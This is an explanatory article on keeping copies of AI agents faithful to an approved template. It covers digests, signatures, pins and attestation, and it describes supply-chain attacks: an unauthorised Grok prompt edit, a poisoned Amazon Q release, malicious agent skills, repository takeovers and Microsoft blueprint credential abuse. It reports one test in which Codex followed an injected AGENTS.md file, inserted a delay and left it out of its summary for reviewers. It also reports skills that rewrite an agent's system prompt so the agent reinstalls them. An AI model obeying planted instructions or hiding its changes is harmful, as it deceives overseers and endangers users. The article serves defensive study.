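# Agent template integrity: checking that copies of an AI agent match the approved configuration

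## What an agent template contains and what it means for a copy to match it

An AI agent is a program that passes a task to a large language model, carries out the actions the model chooses (such as searching a database or sending an email) and returns the results to the model, repeating this until the task is done. Organisations that need many agents for one job usually create them from a single stored definition, the agent template, instead of setting up each one by hand. Each running agent is an instance of the template, and all instances of one template make up a fleet. Agent template integrity means that the template and every instance of it still have the configuration that an authorised person approved.

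Checking an agent's identity does not show whether it matches its template. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) designed a system in which every agent holds a cryptographic key and a certificate, a signed record that ties the key to an organisation and a role. An attacker can replace the agent's model or rewrite its instructions without changing the key or certificate, so the altered agent still passes every identity check. Altering a template is worse, because one edit can reach every instance the organisation later creates from it, each with a valid name and key.

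### The parts of a template

Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for the company's hosted agents, defines an agent as "a reusable, versioned configuration". The configuration contains a model, a system prompt, tools, skills and connections to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are outside programs that offer tools through a shared standard. Its version number starts at 1 and increases with each update that changes something. Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a similar configuration, a saved set of instructions, tools, files and skills that a developer calls by its ID. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* also lists guardrails, human approvals and handoffs to other agents.

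Microsoft's template, called an agent identity blueprint, holds the credentials and permissions that agents of one kind share, but it doesn't include a model or prompt. An organisation may therefore have what it thinks of as one template spread across two or three systems, and a check on one system misses edits to the others.

An imaginary company has 200 agents that handle supplier invoices, all made from one template. Each agent reads an invoice, looks up the matching purchase order and schedules the payment. The table lists each part of the template and an edit to it that a tired reviewer could miss.

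| Part | In the invoice template | Small edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | One dated version of a model | The same name without the date | The provider can move the fleet to a newer model on any day |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any task) | A person must approve payments above €5,000 | One extra zero | Agents pay up to €50,000 alone |
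| Tool definitions | The payment tool's description limits it to invoices with a matching order | Delete that limit | The model may pay invoices that match no order |
| Skills and plugins (packaged instructions or add-on tools) | Version 4 of a tax-checking procedure | "Latest" in place of "4" | The next release reaches the fleet unread |
| Permissions | Agents ask a person before changing a supplier's bank details | "Always allow" | Agents change bank details unasked |
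| Credentials | A login for one bank account | A login for all accounts | A mistake can now empty any of them |
| Guardrail settings (automatic checks on what goes in and out) | Block an invoice number that the company has already paid | Switch the check off | Agents pay duplicates |
| Software dependencies | One fixed release of the agent program | "This release or later" | New built-in instructions arrive with an upgrade |

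A model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so an edit to a description can change which tool it uses. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of some edits like this. In one test, models could choose between two tools that did the same thing, but one description had an extra sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the extra sentence in 78.3% of cases and the other tool in 10.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed a similar gap. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected, but a tool's description needs the same protection as its code.

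Tool descriptions also make up most of what some agents send to their models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request sent by each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents. In the latest release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tool definitions took up 77% of the request and the system prompt 13%. Comparing only the system prompt with the approved text would therefore leave most of the instructions unchecked.

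The same captures show why the agent program belongs in the template too. An instruction or tool definition changed in 29% of the steps from one release to the next, not counting changes to dates and version stamps. Release 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, and the next release, a day later, restored them. A company that let its agents upgrade themselves that week would have run a very different configuration for a day without editing anything. The template for Anthropic's hosted agents doesn't include this program, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents the fact that the program "evolves alongside the model" as an advantage.

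A model name can likewise come to refer to a different model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*). It is hard to isolate how much such a change affects an agent's behaviour. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that a Claude agent declined to answer 32% (±15 percentage points) of forum users' challenges under its default model name, compared with 7–11% when the version was fixed. However, most of that difference came from the surrounding software and the system prompt, so fixing the model version alone would not have made the agent's behaviour repeatable.

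Leaving out a permission setting can be dangerous. The built-in tools of Anthropic's hosted agents run under a policy called always_allow unless the developer configures another, such as always_ask, which requires a user to confirm calls. If the invoice company relies on always_ask, an update that drops the setting returns the tools to always_allow. A change to shared permissions can affect more agents, because when an administrator grants a blueprint a permission that its agents can inherit, Microsoft automatically passes it to every agent of that blueprint in the organisation.

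### Which fields must match

Everything in the table's second column must be the same on all 200 invoice agents, but other fields have to differ. In Microsoft's scheme, each agent has its own identifier and display name, and it can have its own sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Each invoice agent also has its own list of suppliers.

Credentials can belong to the template or to each copy. Microsoft's agents hold no credentials, and the blueprint obtains access on their behalf, whereas Nguyen and Husain give each agent a key pair. At the invoice company, each agent has its own private key to prove its name, but all of them use the same bank login, which the template specifies.

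Some values change from run to run. If the system prompt includes today's date, a strict comparison fails whenever the date changes. When comparing releases, Paixão and colleagues replaced the date, two folder paths, the host machine's kernel version and Claude Code's release number with placeholders. A fleet operator can do the same, but needs to be careful about which values the placeholders cover. A date is safe enough to skip because it has a fixed form. A free-text field such as a display name is riskier if the model sees it, because an attacker could write an instruction there and the comparison would miss it.

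### Tampering, drift, approved updates and prompt injection

If the invoice agents start sending money to the wrong account, an altered template could be responsible, but so could something else, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Tampering is a deliberate change to a template or an instance that nobody with authority approved. For example, a contractor who can edit the invoice template could add an instruction to the system prompt to treat bank details sent by email as confirmed. Every agent the company later created from that template would then accept an emailed change of account number.

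Configurations can drift without an attacker. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives three examples: a manual tweak in one environment, a guardrail flag that someone changed during an incident, and an experimental override that nobody reverted. In the invoice fleet, an engineer switches off the duplicate-payment check on 14 agents to clear a backlog and forgets to switch it back on. Like the contractor, she acts deliberately and without approval, but her aim is different. Comparing configurations cannot reveal that difference, because both cases produce the same mismatch. The company therefore needs a record of who made each change, which is why AWS recommends logging every configuration change with the name of whoever made it.

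An approved update also produces a mismatch. The finance director agrees to raise the payment limit to €8,000, and version 13 of the template replaces version 12. Until the checking program has the new approved values, it will reject correct copies of version 13 and accept outdated copies of version 12. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) handles this by treating every change to an agent's definition as a new registration that retires the old version.

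Prompt injection does not change the agent's configuration. For example, a supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF with a line of white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that processes the file to pay a different account. The model treats the line as an instruction and follows it. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of attacker, who manipulates only the material the agent will retrieve, and not the model's weights, the system prompt or the hosting.

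Nguyen and Husain found that configuration checks did little to stop prompt injection in simulated agents running on five models, all small or old by current standards. When they replaced an agent's system prompt, the attack failed in 27% of trials without any defence, because the model refused, and in all trials once a program compared the prompt with the approved one. Prompt injection failed in 51% of trials without defences and 52% with every check switched on. The checks were direct comparisons inside a single program, so the perfect score for prompt replacement confirms the logic of the check but is little evidence of how it would hold up on a machine that an attacker controls. The injection result generalises more easily, because injection leaves the configuration intact and a comparison therefore finds no difference.

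Tampering is harder to distinguish from prompt injection when an agent fetches parts of its configuration while running. A malicious instruction in the template's own copy of a tool description is tampering. If the agent instead downloads the description from a public registry during a task, the same instruction works much like prompt injection, and checking the stored template will not catch it.

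### Digests, signatures, pins and attestation

A digest is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data with a cryptographic hash function. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters for any text, beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so a copy whose digest matches the approved one is, for practical purposes, identical to the approved text. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* uses digests in the simplest way, storing the digest of an agent's definition at registration and checking the running definition against it at the start of each task. A single digest of the whole template shows that something changed, but not which part. Separate digests for each part, or hash trees that combine them, help locate the change.

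A digest cannot show who chose it as the approved value. The contractor who rewrites the invoice template may also be able to rewrite the digest stored beside it. To guard against this, the finance director signs the text of version 13 with her private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of her private key approved exactly that text. If someone later changes €8,000 to €80,000, the signature no longer verifies. This protection works only if she keeps the private key secret.

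A pin is a reference to one exact version of a component, used in place of a name that can later point to something else. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of gpt-4o, a name that OpenAI can move to a newer model, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which always refers to the same version. Templates need pins too. Anthropic's *Sessions* explains that a developer who starts an instance with only the agent's ID gets the latest version at the time, while one who also gives a version number gets that version. If the invoice company starts its 200 agents over a week by ID alone, and someone updates the template on Wednesday, some agents will run the old version and others the new one. The same can happen with skills, because Anthropic uses the latest version of a skill when the developer doesn't specify one.

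A customer who pins a version of a hosted model also has to trust the host to serve that version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that five documented a version customers can pin. Two published a list of which version each moving name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one the provider had evaluated. Customers cannot compute a digest of the model either, because its files never leave the provider.

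Attestation is a signed report of what a system is running, which another party can check. Before a bank accepts a payment order from invoice agent 117, it could demand a report of the agent's model, tool list and system prompt digest, and compare these with the approved reference values. Nguyen and Husain released software that supports similar checks between organisations by letting a request carry a signed report about the calling agent. The agent's host machine writes that report, so an attacker who controls the host can falsify it. Engineers assign producing, judging and relying on such reports to separate roles, partly because of this weakness.

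### What a match can establish

These techniques check whether somebody with authority approved a configuration, whether an instance loaded it, and whether the instance is still running it. A signature on the template is evidence only of approval, but people can easily assume it also proves the other two.

A copy can differ from its template even when the product works as designed. Anthropic lets a developer override the model, system prompt, tools and skills for one session (its word for an instance) without changing the agent, so agent 117 can start from the approved version 13 with a different system prompt. Anthropic's *Session operations* also explains how to change an existing session's tools and permission policies without creating a new version of the agent. The configured system prompt stays fixed for the session's lifetime, but on some models an operator can append further system-level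 guidance. Agent 117 could therefore pass a check at nine o'clock and, by ten, no longer be required to ask before changing bank details, with no record of the change in the template's version history.

Even three good answers don't show whether the approved template was any good. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, by the security company Snyk, illustrates this with an invented case. A developer connects a finance agent to an email tool whose description contains a hidden instruction to copy every outgoing message to an extra recipient. The company's registry then stores the tool as an approved connector, and two more agents pick it up. Signing the connector and comparing its digest at every launch would not have prevented this, because the hidden instruction was already there when the company approved it. If the finance director signs a version 13 that contains such a tool, all 200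 invoice agents will leak their outgoing messages while matching the template exactly.

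## How agent templates are altered

A template can change without approval in five main ways. Someone inside the organisation can edit it. An attacker can get into the process that publishes the agent software. A component from an outside supplier can become malicious after the organisation has reviewed it. A stranger can take over a component's repository (the online store of its files and their history). A program or an agent can write to the instruction files that agents load. Each way requires the attacker to have different access, and the change shows up in a different record.

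| Route | Access the attacker needs | Record that would show the change |
|---|---|---|
| Insider edit | An account that can change the live template, and a way around review | A log of every change to the live template, with the name of whoever made it |
| Compromised release process | A credential that can add code to a release | A list of the changes in each release, with the approver of each one |
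| Component that turns hostile after review | Ownership of the component, or of a web page it links to | Digests of all the component's files, and a saved copy of each linked page, from the day of review |
| Repository takeover | The maintainer's account, or an account name the maintainer gave up | The repository's owner and exact version on the day of review |
| Writing to instruction files | Code running on the agent's machine, or influence over an agent that can write files there | A comparison with the approved files each time an agent loads them |

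OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. Its entry ASI04, on agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, covers third-party models, tools, plugins and prompts that are malicious from the start or that an attacker has altered in transit. Most of the alterations in the table fit this entry, but an insider's edit doesn't because it involves no supplier. A company that worked only from ASI04 could vet every component and still miss an insider's edit.

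MITRE, an American nonprofit, catalogues attacks on AI systems in ATLAS. Its entry on modifying an AI agent's configuration is defined by what the attacker changes, such as the system prompt or the settings of connected tools, so it covers an insider's edit as well as a tampered file. MITRE notes that such a change persists beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. The entry fits less well when the configuration stays the same and only the component it points to changes, as happens when a stranger takes over a repository.

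### Insider edits

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and violated the company's policies.

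xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not disclose who that was, as Neowin noted. It promised new measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests an insider, although an outsider with an employee's login would fit the published facts too. Either way, the missing check was in the live service, which accepted a prompt that had not passed review.

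xAI also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Publication lets outsiders comment on changes that go through the normal process. It is less useful against a repeat of the May edit, because a person who can change the live prompt directly can leave the published copy alone. Outsiders would then be reading a perfectly good prompt that Grok wasn't running.

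The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI is the only source for both explanations.

If the contractor in the invoice example edited the live template, the version history would show a new version with a time and an account name. However, if several administrators share one login, the history cannot show which of them made the edit.

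### Compromised releases

An attacker who gets into a release process can alter the template there, and customers then install the altered version themselves. This happened in July 2025 to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build settings contained a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

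Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* records that the code started with the extension and was meant to call Q's command-line program. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker's commands aimed to delete users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented the call from working.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and asked customers to stop using all installed copies, including modified ones. On 23 July AWS described the incident as an attempted code change that had not affected any end users. But by 25 July it acknowledged that the malicious code had shipped with the extension and had failed only because of the attacker's error.

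The missing check was a person's approval of the exact code in the release. Comparing digests would not have helped at first, because Amazon built and published version 1.84.0, so a customer's copy would have matched the official one. After the problem was found, AWS published the digest of 1.84.0, which lets customers search their machines for the bad version. A list of every change since the previous release and who approved it could have exposed the problem sooner. A customer who had pinned an earlier version would have been safe while the pin stayed in place, but one whose template specified "this release or later" could have received the malicious code automatically.

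### Components that change after review

A company can review and approve a component and still end up running something else, because the supplier can change it afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker did this in July 2026 on skills.sh, Vercel's public directory of agent skills. On 2 July the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar-looking name. By 5 July the copied skills had appeared in the directory, still identical to the originals, and they began to collect installs. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

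A reviewer who approved the skills on 5 July would have been right. What was missing was a later check comparing the approved files with the files that agents were about to load. That check has to cover every file in a skill, because the main files described ordinary tasks and the harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

By 2 August the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity stresses that these are not unique users, since the counter adds up installs across several skills and includes repeat installs by the same person. It doesn't know how many victims there were. One of the skills already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker set up the copy, so automated downloads may account for part of the total. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security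 company Mitiga, which observed automated accounts downloading malicious skills in bulk and submitting positive reviews.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, announced the research alongside its own free service for testing skills (Zenity, 2026). However, some of its account has outside support. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Other researchers had already flagged two related packages that the same attacker put on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. They caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the hostile skills stayed up for three weeks. These responses support the finding that the campaign existed, but they provide little evidence of how many people it harmed.

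Comparing every file would have exposed the Paperclip change, but it would have missed a skill that the security company AIR built as a test and described in June 2026. The skill was presented as a web page design aid and contained no malicious code. It directed agents to a documentation page that looked as if it belonged to Google's design tool Stitch, but AIR controlled the address. AIR could change the page at any time, and agents would follow the new text while every file in the skill still matched the approved version. Catching this would have required checking the linked page, which reviewers could not keep from changing.

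Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The test was harmless by design and collected only users' email addresses. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's traces on GitHub, including the request to add it to a public collection and the review of that request. The file was still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

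The number of agents involved is much less certain. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, a post from September 2026, puts it at over 26,000 and says that the company "seized control" of them. Constantin reports the figure as AIR's claim, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it. AIR also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that the company had just raised that sum for a product that checks skills and plugins for malicious instructions. Hoppe's evidence shows that a skill like this can get through review, but not how far this one spread.

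Scanners also flag many skills that are probably harmless. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers then examined the software projects around 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, and only 15 still seemed suspicious. The true number could be higher, because they had no reliable list of malicious skills to test against and checked only 18 projects by hand. Still, an operator who rejected every flagged skill would lose many useful ones and would not have stopped AIR's test skill.

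### Repository takeovers

The attacker in the Paperclip case had to persuade people to install a copy with an unfamiliar owner. An attacker who takes over the original repository avoids that difficulty. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes three ways to do this: taking over the maintainer's account, stealing a credential, or claiming a name that the maintainer has abandoned. Existing users then receive the hostile version as a routine update, with no new decision to make.

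Abandoned names are a problem because some skill directories store only a link to a GitHub repository. When a maintainer renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put different files behind the link. According to GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), GitHub prevents this by permanently retiring some old repository names, but only above a certain level of use. GitHub doesn't retire all of them because that would inconvenience users. Small repositories, which hold many skills, therefore remain exposed.

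Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills for this weakness and found 121, or about one in 2,000, that depended on seven repositories a stranger could have taken over. The most popular affected skill on skills.sh had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The researchers tested only repositories that at least five GitHub users had bookmarked, so they probably missed some vulnerable ones. They registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out, and recommended that directories distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub already does.

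AIR Security reports a much larger problem, with repository takeovers affecting 925 skills already in use and, through them, 134,000 agents. The academic study independently found the same weakness that AIR describes, but it does not confirm either number. Holzbauer and colleagues counted skills that could be hijacked, whereas AIR says its 925 were hijacked, and the study did not count agents. Like the figure of 26,000 agents, AIR's numbers come from a company that sells protection against the problem, and no independent confirmation seems to exist.

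In these cases, neither the directory nor the agent checked whether the repository at a familiar address still had the same owner and contents. Suppose the invoice template refers to its tax-checking skill by web address, and the skill's author renames her GitHub account. If a stranger claims the old name, all 200 agents could receive the stranger's files the next time they download the skill, and the template's history would show no edit. Pinning the skill to an exact version of its files should prevent this, provided the agent confirms that it received the version it asked for. AIR found that four major coding agents failed to confirm this, a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell.

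### Writing to instruction files

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for the project they are working on, such as how to format code. Agents treat this file as trusted. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses) tested whether a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) could exploit that trust.

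The team wrote a malicious code library and a small program that used it. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the program's greeting. When Codex ran the program's build step, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the instructions in the file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. It also left the delay out of the summary that a human reviewer would read. The attack worked even though Codex had no internet access at any point.

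NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, because an attacker whose code already runs in the build environment can do plenty of damage without an agent.

OpenAI's reply is convincing for one machine and one task, but less so for a fleet. If a tampered instruction file ends up in the project folder from which a company starts all its agents, they can keep following it after the company has removed the bad library. Each agent would act with its own permissions, which may be wider than those of the build step. NVIDIA's test didn't measure this risk because it involved a single agent and a harmless delay, but the risk follows from how agents use these files.

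Codex followed the file without checking whether an authorised person had written it. The project's version history would not have shown the change, because the library created the file without adding it to the history. A comparison at launch would also have missed it, because the library wrote the file after the task had begun. NVIDIA recommends restricting which configuration files agents can write, pinning dependencies and setting alerts for unexpected changes, along with using two of its own products, a scanner and a set of filters.

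Other configuration files in a project can be dangerous for a similar reason. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in versions before 1.65.0 of the software behind its coding assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The software did not require separate approval for these commands, even though a user who agrees to trust a project may not have read all of its files.

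An attacker can also use an agent to alter its own configuration if the agent has permission to change it. Zenity found a skill containing an instruction to rewrite the agent's system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Another skill replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copycat without informing the user. Deleting such a skill does not undo these changes, so the operator also has to compare every file the agent could write to with its approved version and restore those that differ.

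## How one altered template reaches many agents

The number of agents an altered template reaches depends on how they get their configuration. An agent may copy the template once, when it starts, or read parts of it from a shared source as it works. An update service may deliver new versions to agents that are already running. An attacker may also obtain a credential that all the agents share, without changing any agent's configuration.

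| How the change travels | Instances affected | Speed | Effect of repairing the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied at creation | Those created after the edit | As fast as the company creates agents | New copies are sound, but altered ones keep running until someone replaces them |
| Read live from a shared source | All that read the source, old and new | At each agent's next read | Agents recover at their next read |
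| Automatic update | All that accept updates | Depends on how often agents look for updates | Agents recover once they install a corrected release |
| Shared credential | Every agent the credential can log in as | At once | None, until someone cancels the credential |

Most fleets combine several of these. Each invoice agent copies the system prompt when it starts, the tax-checking skill updates itself if the template specifies "latest", and all 200 agents use the same bank login. Restoring the system prompt after an attack would not change the skill or the login.

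### Copies, shared sources and updates

Suppose the company replaces its invoice agents at a steady ten an hour, so that each one runs for 20 hours, and the contractor edits the template at nine o'clock. By three, when an engineer restores the template, 60 agents have the altered version. The 140 agents that started before nine are unaffected, and so is every agent created after three. But the 60 altered agents keep running until each has completed its 20 hours, which makes 1,200 hours in total. The restored template passes every check during this time, so the company has to identify the altered agents by finding out which ones started between nine and three.

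If the agents read their instructions from a shared source at the start of every task, the edit reaches all 200 at their next task, and restoring the source corrects them just as quickly. But an attacker can put the original text back after an hour, and a comparison the next morning will show no difference. AIR's test skill, which sent agents to a web page that AIR could rewrite at any time, had this weakness. To investigate such a case, an operator needs a record of what each agent read, as well as the current contents of the source.

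After an automatic update delivers a bad version, each copy needs another update to fix it. When AWS removed the malicious code from the Amazon Q repository, the copies of version 1.84.0 on customers' machines stayed unchanged until customers replaced them. Pinning can delay the repair, because an agent pinned to the bad release does not receive the corrected one.

### Microsoft's agent identity blueprint

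A blueprint in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing logins and permissions, combines a shared credential with permissions that agents read at run time. Each organisation has its own Entra directory, called a tenant. When an organisation adopts a blueprint, its tenant gets a stand-in called the blueprint principal. The organisation creates agent identities, the accounts that agents use, from this principal. A blueprint contains no model or prompt, so an attacker who alters one gains access to the agents' accounts and permissions but does not change their instructions.

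Datadog Security Labs' three-part series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) analyses the effects of letting only the blueprint hold credentials. Compass Security (2026) tested this restriction and could not add a credential to a blueprint principal or an agent identity. The restriction stops an attacker who takes over one agent's account from giving it a new login, but it also means the blueprint's credential has to work for every agent.

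To log in as an agent, a program first presents the blueprint's credential and specifies the agent's identity, and Entra returns a token, a short-lived digital pass. The program then exchanges this token for another that carries the agent's own permissions. An attacker who has the credential can do the same for any agent of that blueprint.

A compromised blueprint could affect more than 250 agents in one tenant. Datadog Security Labs gives the maximum as 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant, but Microsoft says the limit applies only to other companies' platforms when they create agents under their own authority. Platforms acting for a signed-in user are exempt, and so are Microsoft's own agent-building products, Foundry and Copilot Studio. An earlier Microsoft page gave 250 as a limit on the number of blueprints.

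An altered template could also reach fewer identities than agents. Microsoft advises that identical copies of an agent can share one identity, because separate ones add management work without improving audits or access control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, instead recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can trace each action to the agent that took it. This advice seems better for the invoice fleet. If all 200 agents share an identity, the sign-in records cannot show whether agent 117 or another copy made a suspicious payment, and the company cannot disable one agent without disabling them all.

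#### Control across tenants

A company can publish a blueprint for use in other tenants, and a credential added to the blueprint then works in all of them. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with a parent company and a subsidiary. An attacker who had taken over an administrator's account at the parent added a credential to a blueprint that had no agents there. But the subsidiary had used the blueprint to create an agent that helped staff who were locked out of their accounts. The new credential let the attacker act as that agent, whose permissions were enough to take control of the subsidiary's entire tenant. The demonstration used Microsoft's real service, so it is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used it in an actual attack.

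Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who can change these objects, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners could make every change to it that the company tried, including adding credentials. Holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles could too, but holders of the roles that manage ordinary applications could not. Owners are the more likely weak point, because an owner may be a developer whose account has few other rights and little protection.

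The tests also showed that a blueprint can always create new agent identities, even when no administrator has visibly granted it that permission. An attacker with the invoice blueprint's credential could therefore create a 201st agent that inherits the fleet's shared permissions, and a check of the 200 known agents would miss it.

#### Permissions that agents inherit

When an administrator grants an inheritable permission on the blueprint principal, it applies to the existing agents and any that the company creates later. Microsoft adds inherited permissions when it issues a token, and they do not appear on the agent identity's page in the administration site. Someone reviewing agent 117 there might see no change even though the agent had just gained access to every employee's mailbox.

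The tokens in the Compass and Datadog demonstrations lasted between ten minutes and an hour. If the invoice fleet's tokens last about as long, a new permission reaches all 200 agents within roughly an hour. Withdrawing it probably takes about the same time. According to O365Reports, a vendor's blog, after an administrator deactivates an ordinary Entra application, the application's existing tokens may work until they expire.

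#### What Microsoft restricts

Microsoft limits the damage by blocking agents from holding roles such as Global Administrator, which has full control of a tenant, and from receiving certain permissions, such as full control of all user accounts. Even an administrator cannot override these blocks. The documentation describes the roles agents can still hold as lower privileged, but they include the administrator roles for Exchange and SharePoint, Microsoft's email and document systems. They also include AI Administrator, a role that Compass found could make every change Compass tried on a blueprint. An agent with that role might therefore be able to alter its own template.

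Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents and succeeded with 944, six of which it considered dangerous. One of the six let an attacker who controlled an agent give the Global Administrator role to an ordinary user account, so blocking the role itself did not prevent a takeover. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft changes these rules often. For example, its documentation used to rule out custom roles for agents but now allows them, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the documentation.

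These restrictions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen agent, but not how many agents one blueprint controls. Microsoft recommends separate credentials for unrelated blueprints, and separate blueprints or credentials for testing and live use. The invoice company could go further and divide its 200 agents among four blueprints, so that a stolen credential would reach only 50. That would not help against an attacker who took over an Agent ID Administrator's account, because that role can change all four blueprints.

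#### Who can repair a blueprint

If an outside supplier owns the blueprint, the customer cannot see its credentials or remove one that an attacker has added. The customer's sign-in records show when a blueprint has logged in with a password-like secret, but Datadog Security Labs points out that a secret an attacker has added but not yet used will not appear there. Datadog advises customers to create a local version of the blueprint where they can, so that they control the credentials.

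A customer that cannot do that can remove the blueprint from its own tenant, which stops the agents there. The supplier can disable the blueprint in all tenants, but EntraDiff reports Microsoft's warning that this can make other organisations' agents fail. Cancelling the attacker's credential does not undo what the attacker has already done with it, such as creating agent 201 or making someone an administrator.

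### Why copies are poor backups for one another

A company may hope that several agents checking one another will catch whatever goes wrong with one of them. Suppose five invoice agents examine each large payment separately, and the company follows the majority. Each agent gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong when three, four or five agents are:

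10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four wrong agents out of five. The majority errs about 0.12% of the time, roughly one-fortieth as often as one agent.

Now suppose that there is also a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the template in a way that makes all five agents wrong. The probability of a wrong majority becomes:

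0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

The chance of a wrong majority has risen to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the altered template. Adding more agents hardly helps. With eleven voters, independent mistakes would almost never produce a wrong majority, but the total would still be 1.0%. The 1% chance that the template has been altered is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at companies. Whatever the true figure is, voting among copies cannot bring the error rate below it.

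The errors also become harder to notice. Five independent agents would all be wrong together about three times in ten million votes, so a unanimous vote looks like very strong evidence. With the shared template, all five are wrong at least once in a hundred votes, and an alarm triggered by disagreement would not go off. The errors would also cluster, because a tampered template can spoil every vote until someone replaces it.

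Agents may not fail independently even when nobody has tampered with them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the joint failure of agents built on the same or similar models "monoculture collapse". In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are all adapted from one model. Criminals find a phrasing that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This can happen without the agents influencing one another, because they shared the weakness from the start.

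A study of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions had few possible wrong answers. Copies of one template probably share more mistakes than these different models did, because they have the same model, prompt and tools.

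Using five different models would reduce these natural overlaps, but it would not protect against a tampered prompt that all five receive. That requires giving each voter a separate template. If each template had an independent 1% chance of tampering, the majority would err about 0.19% of the time instead of 1.1%. This takes more work, since somebody has to approve and maintain five configurations for one job. Separate templates also help only if different people control them, because otherwise one stolen administrator account could be enough to alter all five.

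### Releasing a change to a few agents first

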